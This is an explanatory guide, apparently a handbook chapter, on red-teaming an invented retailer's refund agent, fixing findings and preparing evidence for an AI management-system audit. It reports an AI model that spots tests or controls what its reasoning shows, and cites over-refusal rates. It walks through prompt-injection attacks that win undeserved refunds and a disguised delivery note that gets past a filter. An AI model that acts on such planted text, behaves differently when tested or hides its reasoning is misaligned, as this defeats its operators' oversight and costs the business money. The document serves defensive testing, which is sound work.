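The retailer can make the agent less likely to recognize a test. An account called "Test Customer 14", with an order placed at midnight and an address on "Example Street", is easy to identify as fake. The testers can base names, order histories and spelling mistakes on the patterns in real emails without copying anyone's data. They can also run some scenarios with both realistic and obviously artificial accounts. If the agent pays out in five of 100 attempts with realistic accounts and in none with artificial ones, the retailer should distrust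 any result from artificial accounts.

Searching the model's written reasoning for words such as "test" or "simulation" is useful, but finding none proves little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. After launch, the retailer can run a better check by comparing how often the agent refuses doubtful refunds in production and in the test. A clear difference would be a reason to doubt the test.

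## Fixing the findings and testing again

The invented retailer's testers have handed over nine scenarios in which an attack worked, plus the weaknesses they found while exploring, such as the double refund. For each finding, the engineers reproduce the problem, rate its severity, find the cause, choose where to make the change, make it, let the testers attack again, and record the result. If an attack still works, they look for the cause again.

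### Reproducing and rating a finding

Engineers need to see an attack succeed before they change anything, or they cannot tell later whether the change stopped it. The retailer keeps a copy of the tested version for this purpose, and its engineers run the recorded steps at least ten times because the agent's replies vary.

Severity depends on how much harm a successful attack does, how easily an attacker can carry it out, and whether the harm is reversible. The retailer rated its three attack goals before testing, so only findings outside those goals need a new rating. A low success rate should not lower the rating of an irreversible harm.

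Weaknesses can do far more harm in combination. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US institute CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and at first thought them useless to attackers because of other protections. CAISI then combined the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

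Similarly, the retailer's double refund by itself only lets a customer collect two refunds that the returns policy allows. Combined with an attack that obtains undeserved refunds, it would remove the $200 ceiling, so the retailer rates it critical.

Findings in which a model's output triggers an action deserve particular suspicion. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 41 published vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. Of these, 51.2% were rated critical, a larger share than in the comparison groups of ordinary software flaws. In almost half, a program executed code or expressions that the model had written.

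When the harm is in the wording of an answer, testers can use a numerical scale. For *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft had GPT-4 score its small Phi-3 models' answers from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm), then reported the share of answers at or above a threshold. The threshold was 1 for jailbreaks and 3 for continuing a harmful text, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

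### Choosing where to make the change

The testers named unmarked text in the order lookup as the likely cause of the delivery-note attack. The engineers ask why that text could trigger a refund and find a deeper cause. Within the $200 limit, the agent alone decides whether a customer is owed a refund. The "accounting error" email succeeded for the same reason, so one change can deal with both attacks. The table gives the causes of the main invented findings.

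| Finding | Severity | Cause | Best place for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery note triggers a refund | Critical | The agent alone decides whether a refund is due | Payment software |
| An "accounting error" email wins a refund after the return period | Critical | The agent alone decides whether a refund is due | Payment software, with staff approval for exceptions |
| A former partner learns an address | Critical | The order lookup does not check who is asking | Permissions of the lookup |
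| Two simultaneous emails exceed the $200 limit | Critical | The software checks each payment before recording the other | Payment software |
| The agent guarantees Friday delivery or a free replacement for life | Moderate | Nothing checks what the agent promises | Instructions and a filter on replies |

**Permissions and code** suit any rule that a computer can check, because the rule holds whatever an attacker writes. Ma, Rong and colleagues describe a program that ran database queries written by a model. An attacker could exploit the program to create files on the server. An AI coding tool's patch tried to fix this by blocking dangerous words, but it also rejected harmless queries containing "attach". The developers instead made the database refuse the dangerous operation, which left ordinary queries unaffected. But code cannot judge whether a sentence amounts to a promise, and it can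 have faults, as the double refund showed.

**Filters** screen text on its way into or out of the agent. They take days to add and require no change to the agent. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried with adapted attacks, but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Filters also block some honest customers.

**Instructions** are easy to change, and changes take effect at once. They work well for settling something the agent's builders left unclear, such as what to write when a customer demands a delivery date. They are a poor way to protect money, because an attacker can write text that persuades the agent to ignore them.

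**Model training** can change how a model responds to whole families of requests, including ones that nobody can describe in a rule. Companies that rent a model often cannot retrain it themselves. Training also covers only as much as its examples do. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that training on attacks remains brittle when the examples use too few strategies.

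**Human approval** suits rare decisions that need judgement. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can try to persuade the approver, and that approval fatigue can set in, where people approve requests without reading them. A clerk can check each request when there are five a day, but probably won't when there are 200.

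### Why limits usually outlast refusals

A limit on an agent's actions works even if the model has been completely fooled, whereas a model that has learned to refuse has to recognise every attack, however it is worded. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers defeated it by setting the structure of each command before adding the user's text, so that the text could no longer act as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. A language model has no such separation between commands and other text, so the limit has to be enforced outside the model.

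Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how long each kind of defence lasts. They hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an AI attacker send ten messages per round and learn from the replies. None of the defended versions had broken completely after 25 rounds, but the attacker eventually defeated all five defences that relied on a model's judgement, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. Each breakthrough came suddenly after a long period with almost no leaks.

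A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That result somewhat overstates the program's effectiveness because the scoring also looked for the secrets' exact text, so both would have missed a reply that spelled a secret backwards.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of permissions. Over three runs in the AgentDojo test environment with a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, a language model that can widen the permissions during a task. The attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because disguising the request as harmless also made the agent less likely to act on it.

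This is thin evidence, from one weak model and one style of attack. Under attack, the protection also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed for its user from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

Limits also fail to prevent some harms. A limit on refunds will not stop the agent from writing something false. An attacker may also reach the goal using only permitted actions, an approach that Narisetty and colleagues have not yet tested. For example, a customer could return a box of stones and collect a refund that every rule allows.

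### Replays, variants and adaptive attacks

After a change, testers can replay the recorded attacks, try variants of them, or have someone who knows the fix design new ones, and a clean result means something different for each method.

Replaying a recorded attack tests whether it still works. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of automatic software repair, runs each known attack ten times on the rebuilt program and accepts the repair only if every run fails. But an attack that works one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs even if nothing was repaired, and it takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

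An attack can also fail on replay while the underlying weakness remains. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, examined PraisonAI, an agent-building toolkit that could load and run code from a planted file. Version 4.6.31 blocked the original attack, but a second function that loads tools still ran the planted code. The developers closed that route in version 4.6.32. Garware demonstrates only this case and does not estimate how common such cases are.

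Garware also counts a clean result only if a legitimate action works in the same run. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The retailer needs this check because every attack would fail if its copy of the payment system were down. Each batch of replays therefore includes a refund that the customer is owed.

A variant exploits the same weakness in a different form. The retailer's testers move the planted instruction from the delivery notes to the gift message, which the lookup also returns, and then translate it into Spanish or change the amount. A variant is useful only if it is a real attack. Ma, Rong and colleagues kept a variant only if it worked on the old version and the developers' own repair blocked it. A tester can run every variant on the stored old version and discard those that fail there. If the rest fail on the new version, the repair probably covers more than the recorded wording,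 though it may not stop someone who has studied the repair.

In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how the fix works and looks for a way round it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers compromised one type of web agent, protected by a defence called SnapGuard, 15.9% of the time at first and 80.6% of the time after adapting their attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence, and point out that tests can never prove a defence robust. A failed adaptive attack shows only that a particular tester could not beat the fix with the time and attempts available, but it is the strongest evidence of the three, and a critical finding should not be closed without it.

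### Keeping past attacks in a regression suite

A regression suite is a stored set of past successful attacks that the company reruns after every change. To build one, Zhou recommends that testers first explore freely, then turn some of their successful attacks into repeatable tests. Each rerun checks for broken rules, such as a newly weakened refusal, rather than changes in wording, since a model rarely writes the same reply twice.

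Like the question banks in China's standard, the suite should also contain legitimate requests, to catch agents that refuse too much. Ma, Rong and colleagues found both kinds of failure when AI coding tools tried to repair the 41 vulnerabilities. Depending on the tool, 27% to 44% of the failed repairs kept the program working but left an attack open, and 11% to 25% stopped the attacks but broke something users needed.

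Engineers may tune the system to the list of findings. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call a repair a "fake fix" if it passes the visible tests without removing the cause. They detect fake fixes with hidden tests, which run once when a programmer submits the work. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, they found two fake fixes in 32 submissions, too few to estimate how often they happen.

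The retailer can also hide some tests from its engineers, showing them two thirds of the stored attacks while the testers keep the rest. If the visible attacks all fail but some hidden ones still work, the engineers have blocked the attacks they saw without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers should also keep adding attacks, because a fixed list becomes outdated. *CART* (2026), which uses the result of each test to choose the next, found more failures than replaying the original prompts did on every model where it compared the two.

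### Repair by training, and over-refusal

Microsoft used a "break-fix" cycle on its Phi-3 models in 2024. Its developers prepared safety examples, trained the models on them and measured the results. An independent internal red team then attacked the most promising versions, and the weaknesses it found guided the next round of training. After several rounds, the models gave on average 75% fewer harmful answers to a set of the red team's prompts. Some of the improvement may have come from training on similar prompts, because the red team's findings had shaped the training examples. In later tests of Phi-3.5-MoE, role-play over several messages still produced harmful content in all four languages tested.

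The Phi-3 models also refused harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. On XSTest, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, they refused between 12.4% and 26.4% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused only 2.4% of the safe prompts. It also refused 81.5% of the unsafe ones, slightly more than the medium-sized Phi-3 model's 79.0%. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests without refusing so many harmless ones.

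*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated both the search for failures and their repair. An AI attacker combined topics, made-up identities, goals and tactics into deceptive requests, and favoured the combinations that worked. It attacked a small chatbot and the reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. If the reward model gives harmful answers high scores, training on those scores will not remove them, so ARES repaired the reward model first and then used it to retrain the chatbot. The search took nine hours and the repair took four.

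The discovery rate, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness, fell from 63.5% in the first round to 4.3% after the repair. Liang and colleagues do not describe an attack designed to get around the repair, and they tested only single text messages to a model far smaller than those in most products.

They warn against trying to eliminate the last 4.3%. In many of the remaining failures, people could disagree about whether the answer was harmful. They argue that removing these failures would typically make a model overcautious. They did not try this, but another of their experiments shows the trade-off. The repaired chatbot wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7% before the repair. When they left out the training examples that teach a model not to over-refuse, wrongful refusals rose to 19%, while the share of safe answers on one set of harmful requests rose only from 97% to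 99%.

### How long repairs took at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. Its work with the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse ran from May to August 2025. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's software and how it enforced its policies, and further trained the classifiers that detect harmful content.

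Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's own classifiers but does not state how long any repair took. Testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Testers also encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack rather than patching a single example.

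These accounts come from the companies, which chose the cases to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) supports the main claim, that the government tests led to concrete security improvements, although CAISI is part of NIST. The contrast between one day and several months is a reason for an applicant to find the cause early. A software flaw may need only a small correction, whereas a safeguard that relies on a model's judgement may need many rounds of fixing and retesting.

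### Two cycles for the invented refund agent

In the first cycle, the invented retailer's engineers correct the two ordinary software faults. The order lookup now returns only orders that belong to the sender's email address, and the payment software locks an order while it processes a refund. To prevent undeserved refunds, they choose a filter because it takes two days to add, while moving the refund rules into the payment software would take two weeks. The filter is a second language model that holds back any email or delivery note that seems to instruct or pressure the agent, and any reply that makes a promise.

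The testers replay the 24 attacks that had succeeded ten times each, and every replay fails. They then write 300 new attacks without looking at the filter and run each one once, and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the formula used earlier for clean results gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the success rate.

One tester then reads the filter's instructions and makes 200 adaptive attempts, six of which produce refunds. In four of the six, the delivery note looks like a record that the depot has received the item and a refund is outstanding. The filter finds no command in the note, and the agent treats it as fact. These results do not contradict the 1% limit, which applies only to attacks like the 300. They also should not be read as a 3% success rate, because adaptive attempts are not independent. But under the retailer's acceptance criteria, even one unauthorised refund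 requires another repair.

The filter also harms honest customers. The retailer runs the same 500 legitimate refund requests through each version of the agent. The original completes 480 (96%), and the version with the filter completes 440 (88%). The filter blocks angry customers who write "refund me now" because their messages look too much like attacks. If 10,000 customers a year were owed refunds, the filter would leave 800 more of them without one.

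In the second cycle, the engineers move the refund rules into the payment software, which pays only if the warehouse has recorded the return, the return period has not ended and the amount is within the limit. All other requests, about one in eight or five a day, go to a clerk, who sees the order and warehouse records before reading the customer's email. Since refunds no longer depend on the filter, the engineers stop screening incoming text and keep only the check on replies.

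A tester who has read the new rules makes 300 adaptive attempts to get refunds and customer data, some of them aimed at the clerk, and all of them fail. The agent now completes 475 of the 500 legitimate requests (95%). The difference of one percentage point from the original rate is within the margin of error, unlike the earlier eight-point drop.

| | Original agent | After the filter | After rules in code and staff approval |
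|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that still work | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 30 |
| Fresh attempts that succeed | 24 of 600 | 0 of 300 | Not repeated |
| Adaptive attempts that succeed | Not measured | 6 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Legitimate refunds completed | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The testers add the six attacks that beat the filter to the regression suite, bringing it to 30. For each finding, the retailer records the cause, the change, the versions before and after it, the number and type of retests, and the people who did the work. The record for the refund findings includes the failed first repair, which explains why the second was necessary.

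### When to stop

Another cycle of fixing and testing is worth its cost whenever an attack with a critical result still works. If the retailer cannot afford the repair, it can remove the refund tool or cut the limit to $20, but it should not leave the weakness in place.

The retailer should also keep testing if a model's judgement is the only thing stopping a critical attack. The defences that Deep and colleagues tested broke suddenly, after roughly 400 to 2,800 attacks, so 300 failed attacks would have been weak evidence that they were secure. Now that code enforces the refund rules, the retailer would learn more from a day of reading and testing that code than from another 300 test emails.

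A break-even calculation helps when a harm costs only money. A third cycle would take both testers another three days and cost $7,200. The largest fraud in the retailer's threat model is $10,000, so the cycle would break even only if it had at least a 72% chance of preventing such a fraud. That seems very unlikely after 300 failed attempts by someone who knew the rules. The calculation does not work for a disclosed address, so the retailer fixed that weakness in the lookup's permissions without weighing the cost.

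A further repair may also do more harm than good by blocking honest customers' refunds. Before starting it, the retailer should set the minimum share of legitimate refunds the agent must complete, such as 94%. The first cycle's filter would have failed that test even if it had stopped every attack.

The effort an attack takes also matters. By the end of the UK institute's work with OpenAI, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban an attacker before the attack was ready. The retailer can count on similar protection only if an employee reads the alerts.

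No number of cycles will bring the risk to zero. OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser, expects to be working on prompt injection for years. The invented retailer stops after the second cycle with known risks remaining. The head of customer service accepts in writing the risk that the agent may still make a promise that the reply filter misses. The head of security accepts the risk that the clerk may approve a false claim, on condition that someone checks a sample of the clerk's approvals every month.

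## Deciding to proceed and handing evidence to the auditor

The invented retailer must now decide whether to proceed with its stage 1 audit, proceed with a narrower scope, delay or withdraw. It must also decide what the agent may do in the meantime, because postponing the audit does not protect customers if a vulnerable agent keeps answering their emails. AIUC lists six possible decisions about a system: approval, conditional approval, restriction, suspension, retirement or continued use. The decision record needs separate entries for the audit and the agent.

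### Choosing among the four options

Proceeding makes sense when no critical finding is open and a named manager has accepted every remaining risk.

A narrower scope helps only if the company removes the weak part. The rules that NABCB reproduces require the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client has assessed the risks of connections to anything outside the scope. If the retailer dropped refunds from its scope document while the agent kept paying them, the auditors should object. The retailer could instead switch off the refund tool.

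Delaying the audit makes sense when a critical finding has a known repair. Suppose the new payment rules needed three more weeks and the stage 2 auditors were due in two weeks. Going ahead would risk a major nonconformity, and the retailer would still have to finish the repair. Withdrawal is right when no practical repair exists. If staff had to approve every refund, for example, the retailer might conclude that the agent saved too little work to justify the audit.

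The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 6.1.3 requires "designated management" to approve the risk treatment plan and the acceptance of the residual risks. The retailer's heads of security and customer service have signed for the two remaining risks, but their signatures satisfy the clause only if the company has given them that authority. The compliance manager should check this before the audit.

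The decision to proceed belongs to someone senior to both the lead tester, who ran the test, and the person who wants the agent in service. At the retailer, the chief operating officer decides, and the lead tester supplies facts but has no vote. AIUC likewise doesn't give this decision to outside assessors, leaving the institution that uses a system to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

The officer needs the signed test plan, the testers' report, the repair and retest records, and a list of any acceptance criteria the agent missed. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 recommends that a company whose system cannot meet its criteria reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiency. An officer who proceeds despite a missed criterion should write down why.

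### What a usable report contains

The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School assesses AI systems for medical learners, and its reports are a good model. The lab's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* explains that each report applies to one activity, system version, configuration, group of learners and intended use. Each report covers the methods, strengths, failure patterns and limits, with suggestions for repairs and monitoring.

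An applicant for certification has to add what happened after the test. Its full report should contain:

- the system's model version, instructions, filters, tools and permissions, with the dates of testing
- the methods, including who tested, what access they had, how many attempts they made and who graded them
- every finding, with its severity and the steps to reproduce it
- every repair, including those that failed
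- every retest, with its type, size and the version attacked
- open items, each with an owner and a deadline
- accepted risks, each with a manager's name and an expiry date
- the limits of the work, including whatever nobody tested

The lab lets an applicant check a draft for factual errors about the system and the test conditions, but the applicant cannot change the criteria or the ratings. The retailer can adopt the same rule, letting its engineers correct a wrong version number but not lower a severity rating.

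The lab also says that its 25 scenarios do not represent every possible interaction and that its findings do not cover a company's other products. It states that an assessment is not a certification, approval, endorsement or assurance of future performance. The retailer's report should carry a similar statement on its first page, where a customer or a salesperson will see it.

### Reports that could describe any company

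A report can have every heading filled in even if nobody did the work. In March 2026, Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, faced allegations of this kind. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 493 shared nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. In 259 of them, the auditors' conclusions matched word for word. Some conclusions allegedly existed before the audit period ended. Delve disputes the allegations.

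*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published a month earlier in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, described the wider problem. In it, members of the institute's SOC 2 working group complained about software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours. Some vendors send clients to small accounting firms that may sign large numbers of reports. The vendors answer that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and easier to obtain. The critics work for firms that compete for the same clients, but the AICPA has since acted on the concern.

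The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's new guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Reviewers should class a firm's work as "nonconforming" if the firm ignores each client's particular risks and produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A reviewer who suspects this may compare about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners. The AICPA planned to contact reviewers early in the process starting June 1.

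Giving the AICPA's position in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, vice president Amy Pawlicki said that a fabricated report signed by someone who did none of the work has "zero value", though most service organisations hire credible firms. She stressed that a SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination, not a certification. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* adds that a contract with a tool vendor can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the scope, the evidence or the reporting of deficiencies.

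Red-team reports are easy to mass-produce too, because a program can run stock attacks and write up the results. Before paying, the retailer can ask the testing firm for a redacted report from another client and compare the two. It can also pick two findings at random and have a tester reproduce them in front of an engineer. Very fast delivery is another warning sign, since a firm that reports on 600 conversations the next morning has probably not read them.

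### What the auditor sees

Before a certification audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any records as confidential or sensitive, then judge whether it can audit the management system without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants suitable access. The retailer may therefore withhold the exact wording of attacks that worked, but it must declare this, and the certifier decides whether the omission matters. The application must also name anyone who consulted on the management system, including any red-team firm that helped write the retailer's risk procedures.

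The certifier must keep what it learns confidential. It needs the client's written consent to share it with a third party, with exceptions for legal duties and for contracts such as the one with its accreditation body.

A file that contains only successes is unlikely to satisfy ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 10.2 requires an organisation to record each problem, the action it took and the result, and clause 8.3 requires it to keep the results of all AI risk treatments. When a treatment does not work, the organisation must review it and update its treatment plan. The retailer's first filter did not work, since six of 200 adaptive attempts got past it. If the retailer deleted the filter from the file, it would also delete the evidence that it followed clause 8.3.

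Showing the auditor everything has drawbacks for the retailer. An auditor who reads about the six refunds may examine the refund controls more closely, and a customer's lawyer may later obtain the same pages. The retailer could hand over only its last test, in which none of 300 adaptive attempts succeeded. Every figure would be true, but the auditor would not learn that an earlier repair had failed, or that nobody has measured how often fresh attacks succeed against the current version.

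It is better to give the auditor one register of all findings, repairs and retests. The working attacks stay in the restricted file, which auditors can read on the retailer's screen without taking a copy.

### Confidentiality and legal privilege

Some US companies run red-teaming through lawyers to keep the results out of later lawsuits. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke expect the privilege to cover tests that a lawyer directs in order to advise on legal compliance, though no court had ruled on the question when they wrote. A lawyer's involvement alone does not make ordinary business testing privileged.

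One suggestion is to run two separate exercises with different testers. The retailer Target did something similar after a data breach, with one investigation for the business and another to inform its lawyers. Even then, legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and an opposing lawyer can still question employees about what the system did.

Pre-certification testing is a poor fit for this doctrine because the applicant intends to show the results to someone else. Eichen and colleagues warn that sharing even a summary can forfeit protection for the rest of the material. Faegre Drinker's *The DC Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte* notes that a company waives attorney-client privilege when it shows privileged material to its accountants.

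Work-product protection, which covers material prepared because of expected litigation, survives disclosure more easily. In *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (Sentelle, 2010), a US appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by giving two documents to its auditor, Deloitte. Deloitte had told Dow that it needed them to issue an unqualified audit opinion. The lower court had reasoned that Deloitte was not a potential adversary and that Dow could expect it to keep the documents confidential.

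A certifier's position looks similar, but the retailer's report would probably not be protected from disclosure in the first place, because the retailer commissioned it for an audit and expected no lawsuit. The retailer should therefore assume that a court could order it to produce the report, and the testers should record facts without speculating about liability. The most damaging document would show a known weakness and no repair, so repair records protect the company as well as expose it. If testers found that the agent had already disclosed a real customer's address, the retailer could ask outside lawyers to run a separate inquiry and keep their advice out of the audit file, but the file should still include the facts of the incident and its repair.

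### If the auditor still finds a problem

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. An auditor would probably grade it minor if the retailer had missed one monthly check on the clerk's refund approvals, but major if nobody had ever made the check and the clerk had approved dozens of false claims.

At the closing meeting, the auditors present their findings and agree with the client on a deadline for its response. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no standard number of days. The client must analyse the cause and describe a correction, which fixes the problem, and a corrective action, which keeps it from recurring. For the missed check, the correction is to do it late, and the corrective action might be to appoint a deputy. If the client disputes the evidence, the auditors record the disagreement and refer it to the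 certifier. The client can also appeal, and people who took no part in the audit or the decision handle the appeal.

| | Major nonconformity | Minor nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before the certificate | The certifier reviews, accepts and verifies the repair | The certifier reviews and accepts the client's plan |
| Time limit | Six months from the last day of stage 2 for the certifier to verify the repair | The deadline set for the client's response |
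| If the limit passes | Another stage 2 before the certifier can recommend certification | The certifier cannot grant the certificate until it accepts a plan |

If the retailer's stage 2 audit ended on March 12, 2027, the certifier would have until September 12 to verify the repair of a major nonconformity. A repair finished in the last week might be too late, because the certifier may need to visit again. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to schedule extra audit time for each nonconformity where needed. At recertification, the certifier must verify repairs of major nonconformities before the old certificate expires.

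If evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, such as an agent disclosing a stranger's address during a demonstration, the lead auditor must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. They may then change the audit or end it early. After certification, a serious or persistent failure can lead the certifier to suspend the certificate or remove the failing part from its scope.

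### Changes that reopen the decision

The lab at UMass Chan may require a reassessment after many of the changes on AIUC's list, such as a new model version. That list also covers transaction limits, approval thresholds and memory, and events outside the company's control, such as a new threat or a newly discovered capability. Separately, a certified company must tell its certifier without delay about major changes to its management system. For the invented agent, the triggers work out as follows:

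| Change | Earlier results that no longer hold | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything that depends on the model's judgement | All 60 scenarios, the regression suite and new adaptive attacks |
| New instructions or reply filter | False promises, and possibly other replies | Regression suite, legitimate requests and fresh attempts; all 60 scenarios after a rewrite |
| New tool | Whatever the tool can reach | New attacks on the tool, alone and combined with the others |
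| Higher refund limit or wider permissions | Severity ratings and accepted risks | The payment or lookup code, then new signatures |
| New customer group or language | The threat model | Attacks that fit the new users |

A full reassessment on the original budget would cost $24,000 (two testers for ten days at $150 an hour). A retailer that changed its instructions every month and paid for a full reassessment each time would spend $288,000 a year. A targeted reassessment is much cheaper, but its reliability depends on how good the evidence is that the change affected nothing else. Engineers can provide that evidence for payment code by showing that nobody altered it, but they can't do the same for a language model, because a new sentence in its instructions about delivery dates may also affect how it answers questions about refunds.

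The lab decides whether a limited reassessment is enough, and confirms the scope and fee in writing before it starts. At the retailer, the head of security should make that choice, because the product team has a reason to prefer the smaller test. The retailer should also pay for a full reassessment each year, before the surveillance audit, because a dozen small changes, each tested separately, can add up to an agent that nobody has tested as a whole. If a change would take the agent beyond its approved limits, AIUC wants the company to revisit the decision before it expands the agent's use.

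### The refund agent's decision record

The retailer's chief operating officer has one real doubt, about false promises. Preventing them still depends on the model and a filter, and the testers did not repeat their fresh attempts on the final version. Repeating the 20 false-promise scenarios ten times each would take about 13 hours of reading and cost $2,000. The officer decides to proceed to stage 1 and makes this test a condition of starting stage 2.

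| Item | Invented retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision on the audit | Proceed to stage 1 in February 2027 with the full scope |
| Decision on the agent | Approved with conditions: automatic refunds only within the payment software's rules; all other requests go to the clerk |
| Decided by | Chief operating officer, January 18, 2027, on a file prepared by the compliance manager |
| System | Named versions of the model, instructions, reply filter, order lookup and payment rules |
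| Options rejected | Narrower scope: the refund rules are now in code. Delay: no critical finding is open. Withdrawal: the agent completes 95% of legitimate refunds |
| Test history | First version: 24 of 600 attempts succeeded. With the filter: 6 of 200 adaptive attempts. Current version: 0 of 30 known attacks and 0 of 300 adaptive attempts |
| Not known | Success rate of fresh attacks on the current version; poisoning of the model's training data; weaknesses in the retailer's other software |
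| Accepted until July 2027 | A false promise that the filter misses (head of customer service); a false claim that the clerk approves (head of security, with a monthly check of a sample) |
| Open items | 200 false-promise attempts before stage 2 (lead tester); penetration test of the other software by April (head of security) |
| Auditor's access | All findings, repairs and retests, including the failed filter; working attacks on the retailer's screen only |
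| Reopen the decision after | Any change in the table of triggers, a serious incident, or any unauthorised refund or disclosure |
| Limits | Applies only to the versions named above; not a certification |
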